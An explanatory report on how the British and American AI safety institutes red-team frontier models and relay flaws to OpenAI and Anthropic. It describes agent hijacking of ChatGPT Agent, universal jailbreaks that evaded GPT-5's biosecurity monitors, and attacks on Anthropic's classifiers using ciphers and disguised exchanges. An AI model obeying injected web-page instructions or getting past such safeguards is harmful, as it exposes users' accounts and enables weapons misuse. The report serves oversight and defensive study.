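# AI safety institutes as finders and relayers of model flaws

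## The institutes and the flaws they look for

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. Part of their work is red-teaming, which means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses. Testers usually target a model's safeguards, the measures meant to stop it from helping with harmful tasks such as carrying out a cyberattack or making a biological weapon. When they get past a safeguard, they usually tell the developer privately so that the company can fix it before someone malicious finds the same flaw.

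The best known of these bodies are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which both date from 2023. Neither can compel a company to hand over a model, and much of their testing happens before release, when they can get the model only from the developer. Because the institutes need the cooperation of the companies they examine, it is worth asking in each case what they found, whom they told, what the developer fixed and what the public learned.

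### The British institute

The UK government set up its institute on 2 November 2023, during an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Established AI Safety Institute*. Markson (2023), in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, reported that the Frontier AI Taskforce would become the institute and continue its safety research and evaluations. The taskforce's other work, such as finding uses for AI in public services, would remain as policy work in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The government acted partly out of alarm. In the foreword to DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity" and admitted that the speed of progress had surprised them.

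Peter Kyle, then science secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee ten days later that the new name better fitted the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the government's press release on the change, also announced a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office. It included a new agreement on using AI to help the economy grow with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and is one of the companies whose safeguards the institute attacks.

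In July 2026 the British government broke up DSIT and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, its central department. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) also put AI strategy and public-sector AI adoption there, so the testers again share a department with the people whose job is to spread the use of AI.

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes itself as a research organisation inside government that tests leading AI systems before their release and works with companies to make them safer. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the minister for AI, Narayan (2026), said it had over a hundred technical staff. He compared it to the factory inspectorate that Britain created in 1833 because earlier laws protecting child workers had achieved little without enforcement. The comparison is generous, since a factory inspector could enter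 a mill without the owner's consent and UK AISI has no such right over a model.

### The American centre

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI created the US AI Safety Institute, according to the trade outlet MeriTalk. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security and promised that they would no longer limit innovators. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* linked the change to the Trump administration's preference for light regulation and reported that testing and evaluation would continue.

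The duties that Lutnick's department gave the renamed centre explain much of its later conduct. CAISI is to be industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, chiefly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It looks for security vulnerabilities and hidden malicious behaviour in the AI systems of America's adversaries. It also has to guard American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. These duties suggest a body that both tests American developers and advocates for them. The focus areas that NIST (2026) presented in March have a similar emphasis. Three of the five concern spreading American AI, reducing obstacles to it abroad and tracking competition with China, and the other two concern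 its secure deployment and its protection from adversaries.

A second renaming came in autumn 2026. On 29 September President Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reported that federal agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in official communications. Within two weeks Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) was calling the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The order probably explains the new name, though the main evidence is the timing. The Associated Press confirmed the change in November in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), published by ABC News. The centre's duties did not change. NIST's official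 page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, repeats the 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". Nearly all of the centre's published assessments use the older initials, CAISI, which remain more familiar.

According to the same Associated Press story, the centre's budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and staff reported informally to the White House.

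Neither institute is a regulator, so neither can fine a developer, order it to fix a flaw or stop it from releasing a model. CAISI has a part in the administration's framework for testing advanced systems before deployment, as Reuters noted, but its own tools are voluntary agreements and standards. Other parts of each government have stronger powers, and findings can reach them.

### Peers abroad

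The European Union's nearest equivalent is the AI Office, a part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act and so, unlike the others, has legal authority. Singapore made the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University its national institute in 2024. Japan opened its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a government-affiliated body. South Korea launched one that November within the state-funded Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute. Canada founded the Canadian AI Safety Institute, also abbreviated CAISI, in the same month.

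The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began linking these bodies in November 2024. NIST now calls it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, so this name has lost "safety" too. Its members compare methods and publish shared testing practices. The closest tie is between the UK and the US. The two governments agreed to test models jointly, exchange staff and share access to models, according to the AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*. Shared access matters most here because a flaw that one institute finds may then reach the other before it reaches the public.

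### How a model flaw differs from a software bug

In an invented example, a publisher of detective novels puts a chatbot on its website. Readers may ask it about any book, but it must never reveal the murderer.

Suppose the website has an ordinary bug that gives the last chapter to anyone who asks for a page beyond the free sample. A programmer finds the faulty line of code and corrects it. She repeats the request, no longer gets the chapter, and has good reason to think the bug is fixed for every reader.

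The chatbot has no such line. The publisher trained it on examples to refuse questions about endings (refusal training). The publisher also added a classifier, a separate model that reads each answer and blocks any that reveals the culprit, and it bans the accounts of readers who keep trying. A reader who gets the name anyway has found a jailbreak, an input or method that makes a model give help its safeguards should block. A method that works for almost every novel in the catalogue is a universal jailbreak, which is far more useful to an attacker because it only has to be found once.

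*Securing AI*, an analysis from before ChatGPT by CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, describes how flaws in AI generally differ from those in ordinary software. Data shapes a model, whereas a programmer's logic shapes ordinary software, so a model's vulnerabilities are harder to pin down, though they can be easy to exploit. Patches tend to fix them only partly, and they cost money or make the system perform worse. For example, if the publisher trains the chatbot to refuse the exact wording that succeeded, a reader will get through with a variant. Making the classifier stricter would also block readers who only want to know whether the butler is a likeable character.

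Two of CSET's other points have aged less well. CSET argued that attacks on machine-learning systems were brittle and often failed outside the laboratory, and that a vulnerability might exist only in one user's copy of a model. Millions of people now use the same few chatbots through the developers' own servers, so a jailbreak that works for one account will often work for the rest, but the developer can also change the safeguards for everyone at once. The developer can't do this with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, because it cannot recall or patch the copies. CSET's expectation that the burden of defence would shift from vendors to users still looks right for these models.

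Model flaws are also statistical. A chatbot picks its words partly by chance, so it may refuse a request nine times and then answer it. Testers therefore measure an attack's success rate, whereas a software engineer would want a yes or a no. Even an attack with a low success rate can become likely to work when repeated. If an attack works on 1 percent of tries and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63 percent. After 300 tries it is about 95 percent. Account bans are therefore a useful safeguard, since they limit how often one person can try.

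A flaw in one company's model may also affect other companies' models. Andy Zou and colleagues showed in 2023 that attack strings they had built on open-weight models also worked, at varying rates, on several commercial chatbots. Ordinary bugs can also affect several products, usually because the products share code that developers can identify and replace. With models, the shared cause is probably similar training data and methods, which developers can't replace quickly. A tester who reports a jailbreak to only one developer may therefore leave other affected companies unaware of it.

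Developers also disagree about how much a given flaw matters. Software engineers widely use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates bugs from 0 to 10. Jailbreaks have no scale as widely accepted, and developers set their own thresholds. One company may treat any universal jailbreak as urgent, while another may point out that the attack took an expert several days, that its monitoring would have caught the account, or that the answer is in any library. These considerations are reasonable, but a company with a launch date also has an incentive to raise them. Part of the dispute is about "uplift", the extra ability that a person gains from using the model. There is no settled way to measure uplift, and NIST is taking public comments until February 2027 on a draft guide to evaluating it.

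UK AISI said in November 2026 that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

### The path of a finding

A finding passes through five steps: access, discovery, a private report to the developer, a fix with a retest, and publication. It can stall at any of them.

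Anyone can test a product that is already on sale, but pre-deployment testing requires the developer to give testers access, which it does under a voluntary agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic had such agreements with the American institute before it became CAISI, and CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reported new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing both before and after release. The depth of access varies, and some testers receive a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training, which shows them what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. In the publisher's case, testers would use it to check whether the chatbot can reveal the endings at all, since a jailbreak would produce only guesses if the chatbot was never given the last chapters.

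Finding a flaw can take an afternoon or many weeks, and people, automated tools or both can carry out the attacks. They can also target AI agents, such as a version of the publisher's chatbot that can read web pages and place orders. A prankster could plant an instruction on a fan site that makes the agent order forty copies of the same novel for any user who sends it there. The user may not notice until the books arrive. This kind of attack is called agent hijacking, or indirect prompt injection.

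The testers then report the flaw to the developer and keep the details from everyone else. This practice comes from software security, where, as CSET notes, researchers and companies have spent some forty years developing norms for responsible disclosure. Many software researchers set a deadline, often 90 days, after which they publish whether or not the vendor has acted. A government institute is less able to threaten this, because the developer also decides whether the institute gets access to its next model.

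The developer then changes something, and the testers attack again. It is easy to test too little at this step. Suppose the testers run the old attack 100 times against the repaired model and it fails every time. An attack with a true success rate of 3 percent would still fail all 100 times in about one such test out of twenty, so the testers cannot confidently rule out a rate just under that. At 3 percent, an attacker who tried 100 times would have about a 95 percent chance of getting through at least once. Because these runs cover only the known attack, testers doing a serious retest also look for variants, which takes more time and often means keeping access for longer than the developer had planned.

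Publication is the last step, and it does not always happen. Institutes tend to describe attacks in general terms, without the working details, because a description detailed enough for outsiders to check is often detailed enough for them to copy. The first public account frequently comes from the developer, which chooses what to include in the document it issues alongside a new model. Readers may learn that a government institute found jailbreaks and that the company fixed them, but not how many there were, how long the fixes took or whether anyone tried to jailbreak the model again afterwards.

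## OpenAI, 2025: flaws in ChatGPT Agent and in biosecurity safeguards

In September 2025 OpenAI published *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*, an unusually full account of how government testers had found flaws in its products. It covers two projects. In one, CAISI attacked ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that browses websites and runs programs on its user's behalf. In the other, UK AISI attacked the safeguards that should stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping anyone make a biological weapon. GPT-5 is a large model that OpenAI released a few weeks after ChatGPT Agent. Both institutes worked under voluntary agreements. At the same time, Anthropic published a similar account of its own work with them.

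The post partly promotes voluntary cooperation. But OpenAI had already described some of the testing while the work was still going on, in two system cards, the documents it issues with new models. The cards include a few details that the September post leaves out.

### The attack on ChatGPT Agent

OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent on 17 July 2025. The agent has a web browser, a terminal for running code and connections to services such as Google Drive, and users can log it into their accounts on other websites. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) warned that agent hijacking could do more damage than in the company's earlier products because the agent had access to more tools at once.

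CAISI used pre-release access to learn how the system worked, then attacked the released product and found two traditional software vulnerabilities. It used ChatGPT Agent to help find them. At first the team thought the product's other security measures would prevent anyone from exploiting the vulnerabilities. After more analysis, it got past those measures by adding an agent hijacking attack. The combined attack also defeated several AI-based protections and worked about half the time.

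A successful attacker could have remotely controlled the computer systems that the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on other websites where the user had logged in. For example, if a user had asked the agent to tidy up her email and then compare hotel prices, an attacker who reached the agent during the hotel search might have been able to send messages from her account. OpenAI said that the attack would have required a sophisticated attacker and "certain circumstances", which it did not describe.

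According to CAISI's January 2025 technical post *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, agents can be hijacked because the developer's instructions and the contents of a web page reach the model as one combined input, so the model can mistake text on the page for an order. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT Agent to resist this. In tests with the visual browser, the model ignored irrelevant instructions 95 percent of the time but resisted only 67 percent of attempts to make it fetch sensitive information for an attacker, compared with 75 percent for an earlier OpenAI agent, Operator running on the o3 model. These tests covered the model alone, without the filters, confirmation requests and network restrictions around it. CAISI attacked the whole product, so its result is better evidence of the risk that customers faced.

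OpenAI did not say whether the success rate of about 50 percent meant that the attack on ChatGPT Agent worked on every second try against the same user, or that it worked reliably in half of the situations CAISI set up. Repeated attempts may therefore help an attacker less than the rate suggests. In earlier experiments, CAISI tried five hijacking tasks against an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Single attempts succeeded 57 percent of the time on average, and after 25 attempts at each task the average rose to 80 percent. It would have risen to almost 100 percent if every task had offered a 57 percent chance each time, so some tasks must have been much harder than others. The distinction may not matter to an attacker who leaves a trap on a website, since each new visitor is another chance to succeed.

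CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. This speed does not show that OpenAI gives government institutes special treatment, because it has also acted quickly for private researchers. According to SecurityWeek, the security firm Zenity told OpenAI about a flaw in a ChatGPT agent on Thursday 4 June 2026, and OpenAI had fixed it by the following Monday.

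The speed probably has more to do with the two vulnerabilities being ordinary software bugs, which programmers can simply correct. OpenAI did not claim to have fixed the model's susceptibility to hijacking. It had written in July that it could rapidly update its filters against new hijacking attacks, so the repair may also have included a filter update. Either change would have stopped this attack, but anyone who finds another software flaw could still combine it with hijacking. CAISI's own experts first thought these two flaws were harmless, so developers have good reason to fix even the bugs in an agent that look unexploitable. OpenAI did not report that CAISI attacked the repaired product again.

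OpenAI dated the work to July, so the vulnerabilities were probably open to attack for two weeks at most after the release. It did not say whether anyone else had exploited them in that time. Several cybersecurity organisations had already tried to hijack the agent before the launch, according to the system card, which omits their names and methods, but the two vulnerabilities were still there at release. The public learned of them on 12 September, eight weeks later.

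Even then, reporters had little to go on except OpenAI's own account. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* stated that OpenAI's engineers had at first believed the flaws unexploitable, so that the government testers at CAISI proved a complacent vendor wrong. OpenAI said the CAISI testers had held that belief themselves, because the product's defences looked so good, and had then corrected their own mistake. OpenAI's version is more likely to be right because it is first-hand, though it is also more flattering to OpenAI.

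### Attack and repair in the biosecurity safeguards

UK AISI began its work in May 2025, two months before ChatGPT Agent came out. OpenAI had no firm evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but as a precaution it treated the agent as highly capable in biology under its Preparedness Framework, the company's internal rules for dangerous capabilities. Those rules required strong safeguards. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, an independent analysis of the system card, called this the first time OpenAI had argued that a system was safe because of its safeguards rather than because it lacked dangerous abilities. A flaw in the safeguards therefore weakened OpenAI's whole case for releasing the agent.

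OpenAI had built the safeguards in layers. It trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. A fast classifier picked out conversations about biology, and a slower monitor, itself a reasoning model, then checked whether the answer was safe to show. Staff and automated systems also looked for suspicious accounts to ban. OpenAI expected that anyone building a weapon would need the model's help repeatedly over weeks or months, so it worried most about universal jailbreaks, which keep working across requests.

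UK AISI received far more than a customer would:

- prototypes of the safeguards that OpenAI had not made public
- helpful-only models, with certain guardrails removed
- OpenAI's internal guidance on what counts as biological misuse
- the monitor's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out before it reaches a verdict
- a test setting in which OpenAI switched off selected safeguards and the banning of accounts.

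This access lets testers test one layer at a time. If an ordinary model refuses a request, for example, testers can't tell whether the monitor would have caught the answer. A helpful-only model gives the answer, so they can see whether the monitor catches it. If it doesn't, the monitor's chain of thought may show why.

The two teams met roughly once a week. UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked again. The institute's team included specialists in biosecurity and in attacking AI systems, and it searched for flaws by hand and with automated tools. When a result warranted further tests, OpenAI built special configurations for them.

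By the time ChatGPT Agent came out, this cycle had gone through four rounds. UK AISI had done the earliest work on o3, an older OpenAI model, with older safeguards. The four rounds produced seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent. That carryover is a good argument for testing continuously instead of starting afresh at every launch. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had patched all seven and would share the updated system with the testers for retesting. So at least part of the retesting was still to come when the product launched.

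In the early tests, according to the card, the government testers worked with specific biological queries that OpenAI had supplied. This kept both sides working on the same problem, and it made sense since OpenAI had its own detailed policy on dangerous biology. But it also meant that OpenAI partly decided what counted as a successful attack, and harmful questions that its staff had not thought of may have gone untested.

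From May to August, UK AISI's work led to more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI responded with three kinds of fix. Some reports led to engineering changes to the product. UK AISI had tested the complete product as well as the model, and had found settings in which harmful material could enter or leave without triggering moderation, a problem that better classifiers would not have solved. Other reports led OpenAI to correct how its systems enforced its policies, and the rest led to extra training for the classifiers. UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks against OpenAI's monitoring systems, and OpenAI used them to improve those systems and measure the improvement.

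That last practice calls for some caution, because new attacks may still get through. CAISI and UK AISI had seen something similar in their joint hijacking tests on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model resisted older attacks much better than its predecessor, and the strongest of them succeeded only 11 percent of the time. The institutes then developed new attacks specifically for this model, and the best of them succeeded 81 percent of the time. A developer that tested only the older attacks would have thought the problem nearly solved. Repeated rounds of attack and repair are informative only if the attackers try something new each time, as UK AISI apparently did.

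OpenAI also gave CAISI early access to the prototypes for testing the biological safeguards, but it has published no separate findings from that work.

### A jailbreak that passed every layer

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that UK AISI had found several jailbreaks that overcame the model's refusals without making its answers less capable. The monitor, the second layer of defence, flagged the resulting answers. One jailbreak, however, evaded every layer of the biological safeguards. OpenAI wrote that it "is being patched", so the company released GPT-5 before the fix was complete.

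OpenAI did not mention this jailbreak separately in its September post. It wrote that it had fixed CAISI's attack within one business day and had handled UK AISI's reports in a "rapid feedback loop", but not that a complete bypass was still open on launch day. OpenAI has not said how long the patch took, but a jailbreak that works against both a model and its monitor is probably harder to fix than the two software bugs that CAISI found.

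OpenAI argued in its defence that nobody could have created the jailbreak unnoticed, because an outsider who tried would have set off numerous flags and eventually lost their account.

Other testers had much less success against GPT-5. OpenAI hired 19 people with doctorates in biology, who spent about 380 hours looking for jailbreaks through the programming interface and reported 46 candidates. Three contained information that OpenAI thought practically useful for making weapons, and the monitor would have blocked those. FAR.AI, a research organisation, spent 80 hours and found a possible way around the monitoring, but using it substantially lowered the quality of the answers. Volunteers on a platform run by the company Gray Swan made 28,367 attempts and submitted 277 good jailbreak reports. OpenAI examined 60 examples and concluded that the monitor would have stopped 58 and that its own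 grading had wrongly marked the other two as harmful.

Of these groups, only UK AISI got past every layer and still received good answers. It may be better at this, but it also had months of practice on earlier versions and could read the monitor's reasoning. The published results are not enough to separate skill from access. OpenAI had to fix the flaw in either case. The distinction matters more for judging how likely a criminal would have been to find the flaw, and the testers' privileges are a reason to doubt that one would have.

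The attacks were also a useful check on OpenAI's own figures. GPT-5 used the same monitors as ChatGPT Agent, so OpenAI reprinted the July results instead of benchmarking the monitors again. The reasoning monitor had caught about 84 percent of the dangerous content in a deliberately difficult set of examples, some of which an earlier version had missed. Nobody could tell from that figure whether someone could design a jailbreak for GPT-5 that the old monitor would miss.

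### How much stronger the safeguards became

According to OpenAI, UK AISI thought that the safeguards of the full moderation system had become "substantially" stronger during the collaboration. Towards the end, the testers could still find a universal attack that evaded the whole system, but they needed sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags while developing it.

The judgement is plausible, because new attacks became harder to find even though UK AISI's team knew more about the system every week. Another explanation is that the testers had used up their best ideas, in which case a new team with different ones might do better. AI Lab Watch raised a related problem in July. OpenAI had fixed the vulnerabilities that outside testers found, so it was unclear how hard it would be to find more.

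OpenAI gave no measurement that would help here, such as the hours that the same team needed to find a universal jailbreak in May and again in August. In December 2025 the AI Security Institute published a comparison of this kind for two leading systems released six months apart. Its experts broke one in about ten minutes with an attack that was already public, but needed more than seven hours and a new attack to break the other. Both tests concerned biological misuse, but the institute did not name the systems, so the results may or may not apply to OpenAI.

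Any improvement may also be confined to biology. In a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of UK AISI named the work on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 as an example of his team's method. He said that one model, which he did not identify, took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. He also said that his team had broken every model it had tried and was "a long way from cracking it".

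OpenAI's argument relies heavily on account bans, which it had switched off for UK AISI. Switching them off makes sense, because testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for jailbreaks, which makes the results more erratic. UK AISI and several collaborators made this point in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025). They proposed leaving the accounts open during the main test but penalising testers for each ban they would have received. A separate team would measure how long it takes to get around the identity checks and open a new account, and the developer would add that time to the attackers' total.

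OpenAI published no measurement of this kind, but it did put two days of other testers' traffic through its enforcement process. Its staff reviewed and banned every tester who had been active. So the reviewers can recognise attackers, at least when the system queues all of them for review. AI Lab Watch did not believe bans would be effective, since people can use multiple accounts. OpenAI said it had measures against repeat offenders but gave no details.

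Bans also do little against people who copy someone else's jailbreak. Developing one may set off hundreds of flags, but once it is public, others can use it without the trial and error. To address this, OpenAI planned to monitor social media and production traffic, and to pay selected researchers to report universal jailbreaks. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* similarly advises developers to keep measuring the risk after release, because new methods will emerge and more people will try them.

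There is no agreed measure of what counts as "substantially". *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report published by the research organisation GovAI, concluded that developers and outsiders have no accepted way to judge whether such safeguards are effective or how they compare across models. It also found that current evaluations focus largely on the model and neglect other defences, such as access controls and monitoring after release. Compared with those evaluations, UK AISI's work was unusually thorough because it also tested the monitors and the product's configuration, though its main omission was account bans.

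### What the institutes published

Neither institute published the findings itself. In the few paragraphs of *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, UK AISI confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had given it in-depth access, including non-public tools and details of their safeguards, and sent readers to the companies' posts for the rest. On 25 September, nearly two weeks after OpenAI's post, CAISI (2025) credited its own research and evaluations with "concrete security improvements" but named no vulnerability and gave no success rate.

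These statements support OpenAI's account in general terms. UK AISI welcomed the post and recommended it to readers, which it probably would not have done if OpenAI had misrepresented its opinion of the safeguards. But UK AISI did not state that opinion itself or explain how it reached it. Readers also have no independent list of the flaws UK AISI reported, so they cannot check whether OpenAI fixed them all.

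In January 2026, CAISI had another opportunity to discuss its attack on ChatGPT Agent when it asked companies and researchers for evidence on the security of AI agents. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) cites CAISI's experiments on Claude as its research on hijacking but does not mention the attack. CAISI also asked respondents to concentrate on risks that come from the models themselves and set aside the flaws that agents share with other software, although its attack had relied on both.

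## Anthropic, 2025: repeated attacks on its classifiers

Anthropic published an account of its work with the institutes, *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, on 12 September 2025, the same day OpenAI published its own. It deals mostly with one safeguard, the classifiers meant to stop Claude from helping anyone make weapons, such as biological weapons. CAISI and UK AISI attacked successive versions of these classifiers, and one of their jailbreaks led Anthropic to redesign the system.

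### How Constitutional Classifiers work

Anthropic calls the safeguard Constitutional Classifiers because it is based on a "constitution", a list of the kinds of content the model may and may not produce. In an example from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the list permits recipes for mustard but forbids recipes for mustard gas. Claude uses the list to write many sample requests and answers of each kind. Anthropic adds translations and versions in the style of known jailbreaks, then trains two classifiers on the collection. One checks the user's request, and the other checks Claude's answer as it is generated and can stop it partway through.

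In an automated test, 86 percent of 10,000 jailbreak prompts worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the classifiers, and 4.4 percent worked with them. The classifiers increased computation by 23.7 percent and the refusal rate for harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

Anthropic also invited people to try new attacks. In a first bounty, 183 participants spent more than 3,000 hours on a prototype and found no universal jailbreak, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. In February 2025 Anthropic put an improved version online for a week and challenged the public to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. By its count, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on attacks. Four of them got all eight answers, all in the last two days, and Anthropic judged that one of the four had used a universal jailbreak.

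The 339 people had all got past the first question, according to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), so the count may leave out others who failed it. The four who finished needed an estimated 50 hours on average. Unlike a criminal, they got feedback from an automatic grader on whether each answer was detailed enough, and they faced classifiers that Anthropic left unchanged all week.

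These results are now mainly of historical interest because Anthropic did not use the demonstration's classifiers in its products. The ones it prepared for release were smaller and tuned to block fewer harmless requests, and it acknowledged that they might be easier to break.

### Why the classifiers mattered for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter protections than any earlier Claude model. Its internal policy required them for a model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had not established that Opus 4 could do this but could no longer rule it out. The classifiers, which at first covered only biological weapons, were central to the new protections. Refusal training alone was too weak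 because universal jailbreaks against it were easy to find online.

Anthropic therefore had a strong reason to want skilled attackers to test the classifiers before launch. Both institutes tested several versions on models such as Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 before release, and kept testing afterwards. UK AISI had already attacked other prototypes before the February demonstration. Anthropic said governments brought expertise in intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and threat modelling, which helps testers judge which attacks a serious adversary would try.

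### Five kinds of weakness

Anthropic's September post lists five examples of what the government testers found.

| Finding | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection that got past early classifiers | Patched the vulnerabilities |
| A sophisticated universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges | Redesigned the safeguard |
| Ciphers and other encodings of harmful requests | Improved its detection systems |
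| Universal jailbreaks that obscured harmful text and targeted these particular defences | Improved its filters where the attacks had exposed gaps |
| An automated system that turned a weaker jailbreak into an effective universal one | Was still using the result to improve its safeguards in September |

The prompt injection flaws were the only ones Anthropic explicitly said it had patched. The company gave no dates, success rates or total number of findings, and did not say which institute had found which flaws. CAISI wrote that it had completed its evaluations in partnership with UK AISI, so the two may have made some of the findings together.

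In its May report, Anthropic expected to make simple fixes in one to ten days, though attacks that revealed a fundamental weakness could take weeks or months to fix. For a simple fix, it would have a language model write many variations of a reported jailbreak and then retrain the classifier on them. When Anthropic tried this on old red-teaming data, the success rate of later attacks fell from 11 percent to 0.53 percent, and building the new classifier took less than an hour.

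The original design had a weakness of this kind because the second classifier received only Claude's answer, not the question. In the example of the detective-novel chatbot, "yes, he did" reveals the murderer only to someone who has read the question. More training examples would not fix this. Anthropic said it redesigned the safeguard to address the whole class of vulnerability. CyberScoop reported that the jailbreak was too severe to patch, which goes further than Anthropic's explanation.

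A jailbreak that gets past the classifiers may still be of little use to an attacker, because disguising a conversation can make the model's answers worse. In May 2025 Anthropic reported a trial in which 24 novices planned how to obtain a dangerous virus. Eight had only the internet, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had a protected model and an expert's jailbreak. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet group, while the group with the unprotected model did significantly better than both. The groups were small and Anthropic tested only one jailbreak, so the trial doesn't show that other jailbreaks would be equally useless.

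Later results suggest that attacks vary a good deal in how much they damage a model's answers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported that Opus 4's score on difficult science questions fell from 74 percent to 32 percent under one attack and to 49 percent under another. They concluded that attackers could probably find methods that did less damage.

### Deep access and repeated testing

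Anthropic concluded that testers find more sophisticated flaws when they have deeper access. It gave the institutes prototypes of the safeguards and versions of Claude that ranged from unprotected to fully protected. Testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model, then refine it against stronger and stronger defences. Anthropic also shared the design of the safeguards, the vulnerabilities it already knew about, and the specific requests it wanted to block.

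The institutes' most unusual access was to the classifiers' scores. A customer learns only that the system blocked a request, but a score shows how close the request came to passing. Scores make the search for flaws much faster, especially for an automated system that tries thousands of variations. As with OpenAI, the time the institutes needed is therefore a poor guide to how long a criminal would need.

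Anthropic also concluded that one-off evaluations are useful but that outsiders find more complex flaws when they get to know a system over a long period. At critical stages it was in daily contact with the testers, while OpenAI held weekly meetings. The automated attack fits this conclusion, because the testers built it from an earlier, weaker jailbreak. But Anthropic based the conclusion on experience and did not report a controlled comparison with a similar team that had less access or made only a single visit.

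### The successor of January 2026

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic described a new generation of classifiers. The main change was that an "exchange classifier", which reads Claude's answer together with the request, replaced the original pair. Anthropic has not said whether this was the redesign it announced in September, but it probably was, because the exchange classifier corrects the weakness described above.

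The exchange classifier used 50 percent more computing power than the original pair, so Anthropic added a lighter first stage. In the final version this is a probe, a simple detector that reads Claude's internal numbers while it writes. The probe checks every conversation and passes about 5.5 percent of them to an exchange classifier, and the system combines the two scores. Anthropic put the extra computing power at roughly 1 percent and the refusal rate at 0.05 percent.

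Anthropic paid outside red-teamers to attack each version with eight questions about weapons. It called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if the attack got answers to at least six of the questions, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. The last column counts attacks that got answers this detailed to all eight.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Answered all eight |
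|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Final version with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and found no attack that answered all eight questions. This is encouraging but weaker evidence than it looks, because this was also the smallest test. At the original pair's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 1.14 such attacks. If discoveries are independent, the original pair would have had about a 32 percent chance (e<sup>−1.14</sup>) of passing a test of this size. Anthropic had also replaced four of the questions and increased the top reward since the early tests, which makes the comparison less exact.

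A bounty can also miss attacks that more determined experts would find. Nobody in the bounty got full answers from the two-stage version, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside it found universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. They don't identify these experts, but the institutes are plausible candidates because they already had an automated attack system by September 2025. The paper reports no such success against the final version, but in February 2026 the AI Security Institute published an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

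### How much credit the institutes deserve

The best argument for the institutes is that, by Anthropic's account, their universal jailbreak prompted the redesign. If the redesign produced the exchange classifier, the institutes contributed to the most important improvement in security. That classifier cut high-risk vulnerabilities per attempt by about half, although the estimate is imprecise because it rests on only two discoveries. The later changes did more to reduce costs, and the institutes are not reported to have helped design the probe.

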